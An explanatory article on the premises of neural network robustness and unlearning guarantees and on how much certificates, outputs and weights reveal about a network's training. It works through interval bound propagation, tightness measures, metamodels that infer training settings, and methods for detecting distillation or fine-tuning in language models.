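# What the premises of neural network guarantees reveal about how the networks were trained

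## What a premise about training is, and what it can reveal

A guarantee about a neural network is a proven mathematical statement about the network's behaviour. The statement might be that small changes to an image never change its label, or that training without one patient's record would have produced almost the same model. A premise is a statement that the proof assumes. Some premises concern only the finished network. Others concern how the developer trained it, so publishing them reveals something about its training.

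Developers often have reasons to keep a network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its training recipe secret. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that trains a model to predict patients' risk levels and cannot show anyone the weights because they may reveal health information. Companies treat weights as trade secrets, and an attacker who has them can mount stronger attacks. The training recipe is also valuable. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) re-ran published methods for training robust image classifiers with better-tuned settings and repaired code. In one test, the share of images classified correctly and proved robust rose from 52.85% to 55.99% for the simplest method. Some of the faults they repaired can be found only by reading the code closely.

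Outsiders have the opposite interest. Zhong and colleagues write that regulators and customers increasingly demand formal guarantees, but a guarantee can be relied on only if its premises hold. A clinic that does not know a proof's assumptions cannot tell whether they hold for the model it plans to use.

### One claim about one input

The simplest guarantee concerns a single input x0, say an image. The claim is that every input within a distance ε of x0 gets the same label:

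for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, label(x) = label(x0)

ε is the perturbation radius, the largest input change for which the claim holds. The size of a change is usually measured as the largest change to any one pixel. Researchers call the property local robustness because it covers only the neighbourhood around one input. Verifiers for global robustness, which covers a neighbourhood around every possible input, do not scale to networks as large as those local verifiers can handle. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that people therefore estimate global robustness by checking local robustness at many test inputs.

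The claim as written does not require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) adds this requirement by replacing label(x0) with the true label. Certified accuracy has the same requirement because it is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have been proved robust at a stated radius.

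A toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, computes the score 3x1 − 2x2 and answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. At x0 = (0.5, 0.2) the score is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so the label is A. If each input can move by up to ε = 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, so it never drops below 0.6 and the label stays A.

The conclusion is that every point in that small square gets label A. The premises are that the weights are 3 and −2 and that the machine does the arithmetic exactly. The proof is the worst-case calculation. The evidence is whatever gives someone reason to believe the premises. An auditor might open the file and read the two numbers, or the developer might publish a commitment (a cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it). Even a flawless proof doesn't help a customer if the company serves its answers from a different file.

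For real networks, a program called a verifier does this work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. The verifier finds an input that meets the input condition but whose output violates the output condition, concludes that no such input exists, or stops without a verdict. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so a failure to prove that a network is robust does not mean that it isn't.

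Such a task contains no record of how the network was trained. Most of the disputed premises in this field concern the tools. *FocusBranch* (2026), a method for the case where an attacker may alter a limited number of pixels, includes a theorem that assumes the underlying optimisation solver is sound. The method's only inputs are the network, the image and the pixel limit. The assumption about the solver is not trivial. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet the 2026 organisers counted 955 results in the main track from one unfinished tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, 94 from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner.

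According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible. One response is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. Such proofs are very large, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports cutting their size by 37% to 82% on average. Other premises usually go unstated. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers round. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues add in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that the verifier works on an exported copy of the network, which can differ from the one that runs.

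### Premises about weights and premises about process

A weight-level premise is a claim about the finished network's parameters, and it is true or false regardless of what training produced them. Examples are "The weights are 3 and −2" and "No weight in the second layer exceeds 1 in absolute value." Anyone with the weights file can check either claim.

A process premise is about how the developer trained the network or on what data, such as "The training set did not contain this patient's scan." The finished parameters alone do not settle such a premise because, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, different datasets can lead to the same parameters. At each training step, the program usually takes a small batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change.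 A batch whose examples would change a weight by 1 and 3 therefore has the same effect on it as a batch whose examples would change it by 2 and 2. Someone who replaces every batch containing the scan with an equivalent batch that omits it ends up with the same network and a training record without the scan.

According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), an algorithm can feasibly carry out such forgery, but the chance of finding suitable batches in realistic data is exceedingly low. So the weights may be decent evidence about the training data, though they don't settle the question the way reading off a 3 does.

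The two kinds of premise differ in what makes them true, but that difference is a poor guide to how much each reveals about training. Suppose a developer states that no layer of its network magnifies a change in its input. This is a weight-level premise, but ordinary training seldom produces such layers, so a reader can make a good guess at the training method.

### Why training explains a proof without entering it

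Training is often what makes a network robust, as developers like to say, but the proof of robustness usually doesn't rely on how the network was trained. For fixed weights, a sound verifier's verdict does not depend on where the weights came from. In the toy case, the worst-case calculation gives 0.6 whether the weights 3 and −2 came from gradient descent, from a method built for robustness or from somebody typing them in.

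How a network was trained affects whether the check succeeds. Certified training optimises a network so that a verifier can later prove its robustness. Adversarial training, the older approach, trains the network only on the worst inputs that an attack can find. Mao and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at radius 0.1. An adversarially trained network classified 98.97% of test images correctly under strong attack. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten, so they put the certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images is a small sample, though the same thing happened on the other datasets and radii they tried. A network trained with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, did about as well under attack, at 98.27%, but the verifier could prove robustness for 98.26%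 of images.

Whether a successful proof at scale reveals certified training depends on the radius, because ordinary networks can also be verified when the radius is small. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained small four-layer networks on the same digits using ordinary methods not aimed at provability. At radius 0.006, a leading verifier proved the claim for 81.6% of their test inputs on average. That radius is more than ten times smaller than 0.1, though the ratio is rough because the papers may scale pixel values differently.

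### When training does become a premise

Suppose that the hospital retrains its model every month and wants one guarantee to cover all future versions. The weights of those versions do not exist yet, so they cannot appear in a premise. The claim must instead be that, for every random seed, the pipeline produces a network that is robust at x0. Proving this requires a premise about the training procedure.

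Le and Cao's experiment suggests how strong such a claim is. They trained ten networks with the same recipe and changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. The share of inputs proved robust at radius 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks differed by about 83 points. For this recipe, the hospital cannot use a certificate for March's network to judge April's, so it has to run the verifier again each month. Ten seeds and one architecture are limited evidence, and recipes built for provability may well vary less.

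Le and Cao also object to training many networks and keeping the luckiest, which they regard as tuning on the test set. A proof that one finished network is robust at named inputs still holds however that network was chosen. The objection matters when somebody uses the network's score to predict how it will do on unchecked inputs. A network's luck on half of the test inputs carried over well to the other half for the digits, but only weakly for a set of images of frost on Mars.

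Training also becomes a premise when the conclusion is about the training procedure. The clearest case is machine unlearning, the removal of chosen data's influence from a trained model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, which requires that, for any dataset and any part of it to forget, an unlearning algorithm produce weights with nearly the same probability distribution as weights from training without that part. A single file of weights is one draw from such a distribution, so it cannot satisfy the definition on its own.

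Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can make in this area that can be audited is that it ran a particular algorithm. They compare this with differential privacy, where the guarantee is also a property of the algorithm that analyses the data. Evidence for the developer's claim has to come from logs, audits or cryptography. The developer's word alone is weak evidence, because retraining is expensive and a developer can avoid the whole cost by falsely claiming to have done it.

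### Who is looking, and where the traces sit

An outsider learns different things from a stated premise depending on what they can already see. Three kinds of observer cover most cases, and the hospital's model has all three. A patients' group sees only the published certificate, a checkable record that a property holds for a given network, often at a given input. A clinic that licenses the model can also query it and study the answers. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement has the weights, as does everyone if the hospital releases them.

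The auditor seldom learns anything new from a weight-level premise, because they could work it out themselves, though some properties take a lot of computation. The same premise may be entirely new to the patients' group. A process premise can be new to all of them, because even the auditor can only guess at the training history from the weights.

A training fingerprint is a feature of a premise, certificate or model that makes some training methods more likely than others to have been used. In a guarantee, the fingerprint can be something in the statement, the choice of verifier, or just the fact that verification succeeded.

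The statement includes the reported figures. Suppose a developer announces 78.8% ordinary accuracy and 64.4% certified accuracy at radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In tests by Mao and colleagues, plain interval-bound training reached 67.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, while three later variants all reached between 77% and 79% ordinary accuracy and between 63.6% and 64.4% certified accuracy. A reader of the announcement can probably rule out the plain method but has little basis for choosing among the variants. The statement can also include the architecture. Zhong and colleagues' system uses a zero-knowledge proof (one that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else) to hide the weights, but the statement it proves includes the network's architecture and layer sizes.

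The choice of verifier reveals most when the verifier is specialised. Some algorithms work only on "two-level lattice" networks, a rare design that permits very fast checking, so a developer who names one of these algorithms also discloses the network's design. The winner of the 2026 competition, whose team entered it on every benchmark, works on so many kinds of network that naming it reveals very little. A fast, crude verifier can reveal more than a powerful one, because good results from it suggest that somebody prepared the network for it. For one competition benchmark, the proposers discarded the images that a basic bounding method could already verify, and they mention that the same method had been part of the training.

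A successful proof is evidence of how a network was trained when networks with ordinary training would have failed. Failure is harder to interpret. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with a state-of-the-art certified training method. Across the six, 2,994 of 60,000 checks still exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the rate for one network was 14.33%. A small share of unproved inputs is therefore not evidence that the developer skipped certified training.

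### Counting what a premise adds

Added disclosure is what an observer learns about training from a stated premise, beyond what the observer could already infer. When n candidate training methods are equally likely, the observer's uncertainty is log2(n) bits. Added disclosure can then be measured as the uncertainty before reading the premise minus the uncertainty after.

Suppose the patients' group considers ten training methods equally likely, and the hospital then states a premise that only two of them satisfy. The added disclosure is log2(10) − log2(2) = 3.3 − 1 = 2.3 bits. The clinic had already narrowed the methods to four, including those two, by querying the model for weeks. For the clinic, the same premise adds log2(4) − log2(2) = 1 bit. An auditor who had already narrowed the methods to those two by inspecting the weights learns nothing new.

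Real candidates are rarely equally likely, and subtracting the uncertainty after an observation from the uncertainty before it can then mislead. Suppose an observer gives certified training a 10% chance, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Verification succeeds, and success was nine times as likely under certified training as under ordinary training. The chance rises to 50%, which is a full bit of uncertainty, so the observer has learned a good deal but is less sure than before. Uncertainty cannot rise on average across all possible observations, but for a single observation with lopsided odds, the likelihood ratio, here nine, is a better measure of what the observer learned.

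The number of bits also depends on who listed the candidates and how finely they divided them. A developer may lose nothing if a bit only separates two textbook methods, but it could lose a lead over its competitors if the bit points to an unpublished one.

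## What outsiders can infer about training without being told

An observer learns little from a stated premise if they could have guessed it from the network itself. Researchers have measured how accurate such guesses can be, mostly by training a classifier to recognise the training settings of other networks.

Researchers train thousands of networks with randomly chosen settings and record the settings of each. They then train a second classifier, called a metamodel, on this collection. It predicts one setting from a network's weights or answers, such as the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). The researchers test its accuracy on networks that they held back.

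### Guessing from a network's answers

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues inferred details of how networks were built and trained using only queries. They trained 10,000 classifiers on the MNIST digits, which took 40 days of GPU time, and discarded any with accuracy below 98%. The networks differed in eight attributes of their architecture and four of their training: the optimiser, the batch size, the amount of training data and which portion of the dataset it came from. The researchers then trained a metamodel on 5,000 of the networks to predict these attributes from a network's responses to queries, and tested it on 1,000 others.

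In the simplest version, every network receives the same 100 images of digits. Each network answers with ten probabilities per image, one per digit, so the metamodel works from 1,000 numbers. It picked the right optimiser out of three 71.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. It picked the right portion of the dataset out of seven (all of it, either half or any quarter) 90.0% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing. It was much worse at batch size, with 50.4% against 33.3%. A second version also optimises the query images. That raised the figures to 79.3% for the optimiser and 95.6% for the portion of data, but the optimised images look unnatural, so a developer who monitors queries could notice them.

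These accuracies show how much a premise would still add. An observer who considers three optimisers equally likely has log2(3) = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the observer runs the simple version and its wrong guesses fall evenly on the other two optimisers, the chances become 71.8%, 14.1% and 14.1%, and the uncertainty falls to 1.14 bits. A premise that names the optimiser would then reveal 1.14 bits on average, compared with 1.58 for someone who had sent no queries. For the portion of data, the same calculation takes the uncertainty from 2.81 bits to 0.73, so the observer already has most of the information a premise could reveal.

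The test networks came from the same population as the training networks, which makes the metamodel look more accurate than it would be on unfamiliar networks. Oh and colleagues also tried targets unlike anything in the training collection. In one test, they trained the metamodel only on networks that used SGD or Adam, and all the targets used a third optimiser, RMSprop. The scores exclude the optimiser itself, because a metamodel trained without any RMSprop examples cannot output "RMSprop". On the remaining attributes, the simple version kept 83.0% of its usual advantage over chance, and the version with optimised images kept 88.5%. When the targets also had a larger batch size than any network in the collection, the figures fell to 64.2% and 70.0%. Guesses about unfamiliar targets were therefore less accurate but still better than chance.

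### Guessing from the weights

An observer who has the weights file doesn't need to query the network. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (*Classifying the classifier*, 2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers on five datasets, with between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights each. For the networks that shared one fixed architecture, they fed all 92,868 weights of each into a deep metamodel. It predicted the dataset, optimiser, activation function, initialisation method and use of data augmentation "with fairly high accuracy", and failed only on batch size.

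Much of this information is easy to extract. A linear classifier using summary statistics of each layer, such as means and percentiles, performed almost as well as the deep one. The evidence about the optimiser was mostly in the bias weights of the convolutional layers, while evidence about the dataset was mainly in the first layer's filters, which respond to edges and so reflect how sharp the edges in the training images are. A deep metamodel given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, still performed well.

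In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) used four collections of about 30,000 networks, each network with 4,970 parameters. Depending on the collection, their best method identified the optimiser 72.5% to 79.9% of the time, the activation function 87.2% to 90.1% and the initialisation method 91.0% to 95.7%.

The last figure is probably too optimistic for an auditor. All the networks in these collections shared one random seed, so networks with the same initialisation method may have had the same starting weights, which a classifier can learn to recognise. Schürholt and colleagues also built a smaller collection in which each network had its own seed. A classifier using the raw weights of those networks picked the right initialisation method from four options only 38.3% of the time. Eilertsen and colleagues found initialisation the easiest setting to recognise, but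 one of their options set every starting weight to 0.1, a much cruder difference than most developers' choices would leave.

The number of candidates matters too. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used volunteers' home computers to train networks to imitate simple machines, then tested whether classifiers could identify which machine's data each network had learned from. With five candidates, the best classifiers were right 99% to 100% of the time. With 100 candidates, the best was right 46% of the time. This drop can't be attributed to the number of candidates alone, because the second set of networks was about thirty times larger and the machines were very similar to each other. Clemens also didn't tune the classifiers.

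The 46% result provides about as many bits of information as the perfect one. Guessing perfectly among five options removes all 2.3 bits of uncertainty. Guessing among 100 with 46% accuracy removes about 2.1 of 6.6 bits, if the errors are evenly spread. A premise that named the training data would therefore add nothing in the first case and about 4.6 bits in the second.

All of this is early work on tiny networks. The method doesn't carry over directly to large language models, because nobody is going to train 10,000 of them with random settings to build a metamodel.

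### Larger models

Research on large language models has mostly addressed narrower questions, such as whether one model descends from another, which need a handful of comparisons rather than thousands of trained networks. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so its outputs still match its parent's more often than an unrelated model's. The test checks whether the suspected parent's match rate is significantly higher than that of the best-matching unrelated control model. It doesn't use a fixed threshold because heavy fine-tuning lowers the match rate. *Stemma* (2026) sorts answers into a finite set of decisions before comparing them, so that changes of wording matter less, and reports more consistent results than earlier methods.

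Outsiders can also look for signs of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that shared word sequences were an unreliable clue, but that students do pick up the sequences of parts of speech that their teachers tend to use.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much stronger results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they collect answers and compute

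score = (loss of the earlier version) − (loss of the student)

where the loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of the teacher's answers. A low loss means that the model finds the answers predictable. Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.0 to 0.7, while on teacher B's simpler answers it falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The student finds B's answers more predictable, so a direct comparison would pick B. The scores are 0.3 for A and 0.05 for B, so the method picks A.

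Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved on their starting model. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for every student. Using the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for 28.6% of one teacher's students and for none of the others. The students were fairly small, at 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and each had a single teacher in the last stage of training, which is simpler than many commercial pipelines. The observer needs token probabilities, a suitable earlier version of the student and a list of candidate teachers. When applied to QwQ-32B, a publicly released model, the method ranked DeepSeek R1 as the best match. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

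Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a different kind of trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. For the first five tokens of each sample, the method subtracts the base model's internal activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences. Standard interpretability tools can turn this average into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

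The researchers gave such clues to an AI agent, with no hint about the subject, and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Simply mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned its task less well.

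With these methods, outsiders can infer much more than before about a model's ancestry, its teacher and the subject of its fine-tuning, but little more about the rest of its training. None of the methods recovers a large model's optimiser or the objective its developer trained it to minimise.

### Methods that are on nobody's list

A metamodel can output only the settings in its collection, so if a developer has invented a new training method, the metamodel will assign the network to whichever known method it most resembles. A premise can describe the new method because a developer writes it in words. For example, "After every tenth step, we shrank each layer's weights until the layer no longer magnified any change in its input" describes a procedure whether or not anybody has published it.

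Some methods are partial exceptions. Schürholt and colleagues predicted a number, the learning rate (the size of each training step), rather than choosing from a list. Their predictions explained 37% to 49% of its variance, and such a prediction can be a value that no network in the collection had. But someone still had to decide beforehand to predict the learning rate. Rawat and colleagues' method can show that no candidate stands out, though this doesn't identify the real teacher. The agent that describes fine-tuning in free text comes closest to escaping the limit, since it can name a subject that nobody listed, but it describes only what the data was about, not how the developer trained on it.

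So the limit to known candidates holds well for training methods and less well for training data. How the developer words the premise also matters. Several methods could produce weights for which "no layer magnifies a change in its input", so a reader who learns this still doesn't know the new procedure, whereas the sentence about shrinking weights every tenth step reveals it.

That kind of disclosure can also help reveal how other models were trained. Once competitors have read about the method, they can train networks with it, add them to a metamodel's collection and look for the same traces in the developer's other products. The calculation in bits leaves this out, because a method that isn't on the observer's list has no starting probability.

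### What each observer can work out unaided

The patients' group cannot use any of these techniques because it sees only the hospital's certificate. Before reading the premises, it knows only what is common practice for models of this type, so almost any specific detail about training in the premises is new to it.

What the clinic can learn depends on the form of the answers it receives. Averaged over all twelve attributes, Oh and colleagues' simple version reached 73.4% accuracy with full probabilities and 69.7% with a ranking of the ten digits. With only the top label, it reached 39.5%, against 34.9% for chance. Its accuracy on the optimiser was then 36.1%, barely better than guessing. Using a single specially made image gave 45.7% accuracy on the optimiser, even with only the top label. If the hospital's model returns just "high risk" or "low risk", the clinic probably can't learn much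 about training this way.

A clinic that receives full numerical outputs might be able to reconstruct the weights. Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (*Sequencing the Neurome*, 2024) used 5.5 million queries to rebuild a network of 1.6 million parameters. Every parameter was within 0.0001 of the original, after allowing for changes that don't affect the outputs, such as reordering neurons. The attack requires the exact architecture, which the zero-knowledge system of Zhong and colleagues makes public. It also assumes standard initialisation and gradient-based training, and it sometimes failed on networks whose layers narrow too quickly or too slowly. Limiting queries would make the attack much harder.

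The auditor can use the weights of a small network with ordinary settings to make a good guess at the optimiser and at which of a few datasets the developer used, provided that they first train a suitable collection of networks for comparison. If they suspect interval-bound or differentially private training, they would have to include networks trained in those ways. For a large fine-tuned model, an auditor who also has the base model can often tell what the fine-tuning was about, unless the developer mixed in other text. The auditor still can't establish from the weights whether the data included a particular patient's scan.

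## Networks trained with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds a network's outputs by passing a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the layers. A developer can use it to check a finished network or to train one to pass the check. The resulting proof's premises are only about the weights, so the developer never needs to say how it trained the network. But training on intervals changes the weights in a recognisable way, and a reader can often infer something about the training from the proof's success alone.

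### From input to output, one layer at a time

IBP describes each layer by a box, which has a centre c and a radius δ for every neuron. At the input, the centre is the image x0 and every radius is ε. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, set out the rules for the layers that follow. A linear layer with weights W and biases b gives

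new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|δ

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The radius needs absolute values because a negative weight widens the range of outputs as much as a positive one does. ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on both ends of each interval, so an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 becomes one from 0 to 0.3.

A toy network has a hidden layer that computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. It applies ReLU to both, adds the results, and answers A if the total exceeds 0.7. At x0 = (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, h1 has centre 0.7 and radius 0.2, and h2 has centre 0.3 and radius 0.2. Neither interval reaches below zero, so ReLU changes nothing. The total therefore has centre 1.0 and radius 0.4, which gives an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. Since 0.6 is below 0.7, IBP cannot prove that the answer stays A.

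The answer does stay A. While both hidden values are positive, the total is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval was too wide because h1 is lowest when x2 is low, while h2 is lowest when x2 is high. IBP bounds each neuron separately, so it allows for both minimums at once.

### Training on the worst case

A classifier gives each class a score, and training usually minimises the loss

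ln(1 + Σ exp(y_i − y_t))

where y_t is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the scores y_i of all the others. To make the network robust, a developer would like to minimise the largest loss that any input within ε of x0 can cause. Computing that maximum is generally intractable. Adversarial training substitutes the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which may be too low because the attack may miss something worse. Certified training usually substitutes an upper bound on each difference y_i − y_t, so its loss is never too low.

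Mao and colleagues describe a small two-class network in which the wrong class's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one, but the interval bound allows it to be 0.6 above. The true worst-case loss is ln(1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.55, while the interval loss is ln(1 + exp(0.6)) = 1.04. Gradient descent can lower the interval loss by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that the intervals overestimate less. Training this way therefore makes the network easier to check specifically with intervals.

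More precise bounds than intervals exist, and one would expect them to train better networks. In practice they usually train worse ones, apparently because they make the optimisation problem harder. Plain IBP has its own drawback, which is that it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so most newer methods use the intervals more sparingly:

- CROWN-IBP keeps intervals for the hidden layers but computes tighter bounds for the output.
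- SABR uses an attack to find a bad input, then passes only a small box around that input through the network.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. STAPS combines this with SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP adds two losses: (1 − w) × attack loss + w × interval loss.

These methods can use very little interval training. For *CTBENCH*, a later benchmark, Mao and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and chose w = 0.01 at radius 2/255 and w = 0.5 at radius 8/255.

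### Tightness

The toy network shows how to measure the mark that interval training leaves. Tightness is the exact radius of the output divided by the radius that IBP computes layer by layer. In matrix form, the toy network has W2 = [1, 1], and W1 has rows [1, 1] and [1, −1]. To get the exact radius, multiply the matrices first and then remove the minus signs:

|W2W1| = [2, 0], so the radius is 2ε + 0ε = 2ε

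IBP removes the minus signs first and then multiplies:

|W2||W1| = [2, 2], so the radius is 2ε + 2ε = 4ε

The tightness is 2ε/(4ε) = 0.5. If every entry of W1 were 1, both calculations would give 4ε and the tightness would be 1, so the intervals would be exact.

Mao and colleagues prove that the intervals of a two-layer linear network are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite signs. Each path runs through one hidden neuron, and its weight product is the product of the two weights along it. In the toy network, x2 reaches the output through h1 with product 1 and through h2 with product −1, so the condition fails. The version whose weights are all 1 satisfies it.

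This condition severely restricts what the network can compute. Suppose a two-layer linear network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs meets it, and no weight or entry of W2W1 is zero. The signs in one row and one column of W2W1 then determine all the others, so only 19 of the 100 signs can vary independently. This restriction helps explain why networks trained with plain IBP lose so much accuracy.

Networks start out far from this condition. With random starting weights and 500 hidden neurons, a two-layer linear network has an expected tightness of about 0.056, and adding layers reduces it exponentially. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't affect tightness, because both radii change equally, so a developer can't produce high tightness by accident just by keeping the weights small. For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness around each input for changes too small to switch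 any neuron on or off.

A small four-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 with five methods. Among them, PGD is the standard form of adversarial training, COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a weak addition to adversarial training.

| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
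| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

An auditor who measures a tightness of 0.95 can be fairly confident that the developer trained with intervals, but can't tell from that number alone which method the developer used. SABR at 8/255 has that tightness, and plain IBP at some radius between 2/255 and 8/255 probably does too. Mao and colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that training passes through the network, and different methods can use boxes of the same size.

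A low value is harder to interpret. COLT's tightness at 2/255 is only 0.009, yet its published certified accuracy on this architecture is 60.7%, compared with 51.3% for IBP. In the *CTBENCH* experiments, the best certified networks at small radii also had tightness close to zero. Interval training is therefore easiest to detect in networks trained with the older, less accurate methods, and a low value doesn't establish that the developer used ordinary training.

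### Other traces in the weights

An auditor can also measure what share of neurons a normal test image activates. Mao and colleagues report that ordinary training leaves 42.99% active on the MNIST digits and 35.79% on CIFAR-10, and that certified networks have sparser activations. This share doesn't identify the training method very well. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than plain IBP at radius 0.1 but more at radius 0.3. EDAC, a strong adversarial training method, followed the same pattern, although the verifier could prove nothing about EDAC-trained networks.

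Counting unstable neurons, which switch on or off somewhere within ε of the image, works better. Each one makes verification harder because a complete verifier may have to treat its on and off cases separately. On the digits at radius 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC.

The share of unstable neurons also differs among the certified methods. Mao and colleagues estimated it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using sampling for a lower limit and intervals for an upper limit. The limits were 0.97% and 1.26% for plain IBP, and 1.53% and 3.42% for MTL-IBP. The wider gap for MTL-IBP is another sign that it relies less on tight intervals.

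These measurements require the weights, but some certificates may reveal the same information indirectly. For example, if a proof log lists every neuron for which the verifier considered both cases, a reader can estimate how many neurons were unstable.

### What a successful certificate gives away

Published scores alone can reveal something about how a network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with each method for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, and the percentages that intervals alone and a complete verifier could prove robust.

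| Training method | Classified correctly | Proved by intervals alone | Proved by a complete verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 88.67 | not reported | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 0.72 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 64.41 |

"About 0" again means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images in the time allowed. A verifier that could prove a quarter of all images would still fail on ten typical ones about 6% of the time (0.75^10 = 0.056). But even a quarter is far below the 56% to 64% that the certified methods reach. A developer that announces a score in that range has almost certainly used certified training, at least if the score comes from a verifier like this one.

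A certificate for a single image is much weaker evidence of how a network was trained. If the verifier can certify 56% of images for a network with certified training and 25% for an adversarially trained one, a certificate is only 2.2 times as likely under certified training. An observer who started at even odds would then put the chance of certified training at 69%.

The observer can't multiply by that ratio again for every further image, because some images are easy for every network and others are hard for all of them. All six certified networks could be proved robust on 4,311 of the 10,000 test images, and none of the six could on 2,350. If successes were independent, those counts would have been about 507 and 35. The images that a network passes are therefore largely easy ones, and any information about the particular method must come from the 3,339 images on which the networks differed.

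Unlike the patients' group, a clinic that can query the model can measure its ordinary accuracy without a certificate. Ordinary training of this network reaches 91.27%, so 67% would make the clinic suspect that the developer had traded accuracy for something else.

### Identifying the method within the family

At radius 2/255, the gap in certified accuracy between plain IBP and MTL-IBP is far larger than the effect of the random seed. Over three seeds, plain IBP averaged 55.32% with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the six certified methods all scored between 93.64% and 93.95%, a range of 0.31 points, while changing the seed alone gave standard deviations of up to 0.21 points. If the six methods are considered equally likely beforehand, a score of 93.8% removes hardly any of the log2(6) = 2.58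 bits of uncertainty about which one was used.

The opposite seems to be true for Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs with many more classes. At radius 1/255, MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 27.73%, and none of the other five methods exceeded 22.31%. From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that a developer announcing 27.7% had used MTL-IBP.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos show why that conclusion would be unsafe. Every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and earlier comparisons usually picked one combination per method. They instead searched for the whole range of best trade-offs, with 300 trials for each method on each task. On Tiny ImageNet, they improved MTL-IBP by about 2 points on both measures and found that SABR could achieve comparable results. SABR's certified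 accuracy had been 20.96% in *CTBENCH*, so a reader who had ruled it out at 27.7% would have mistaken poor tuning for a limit of the method.

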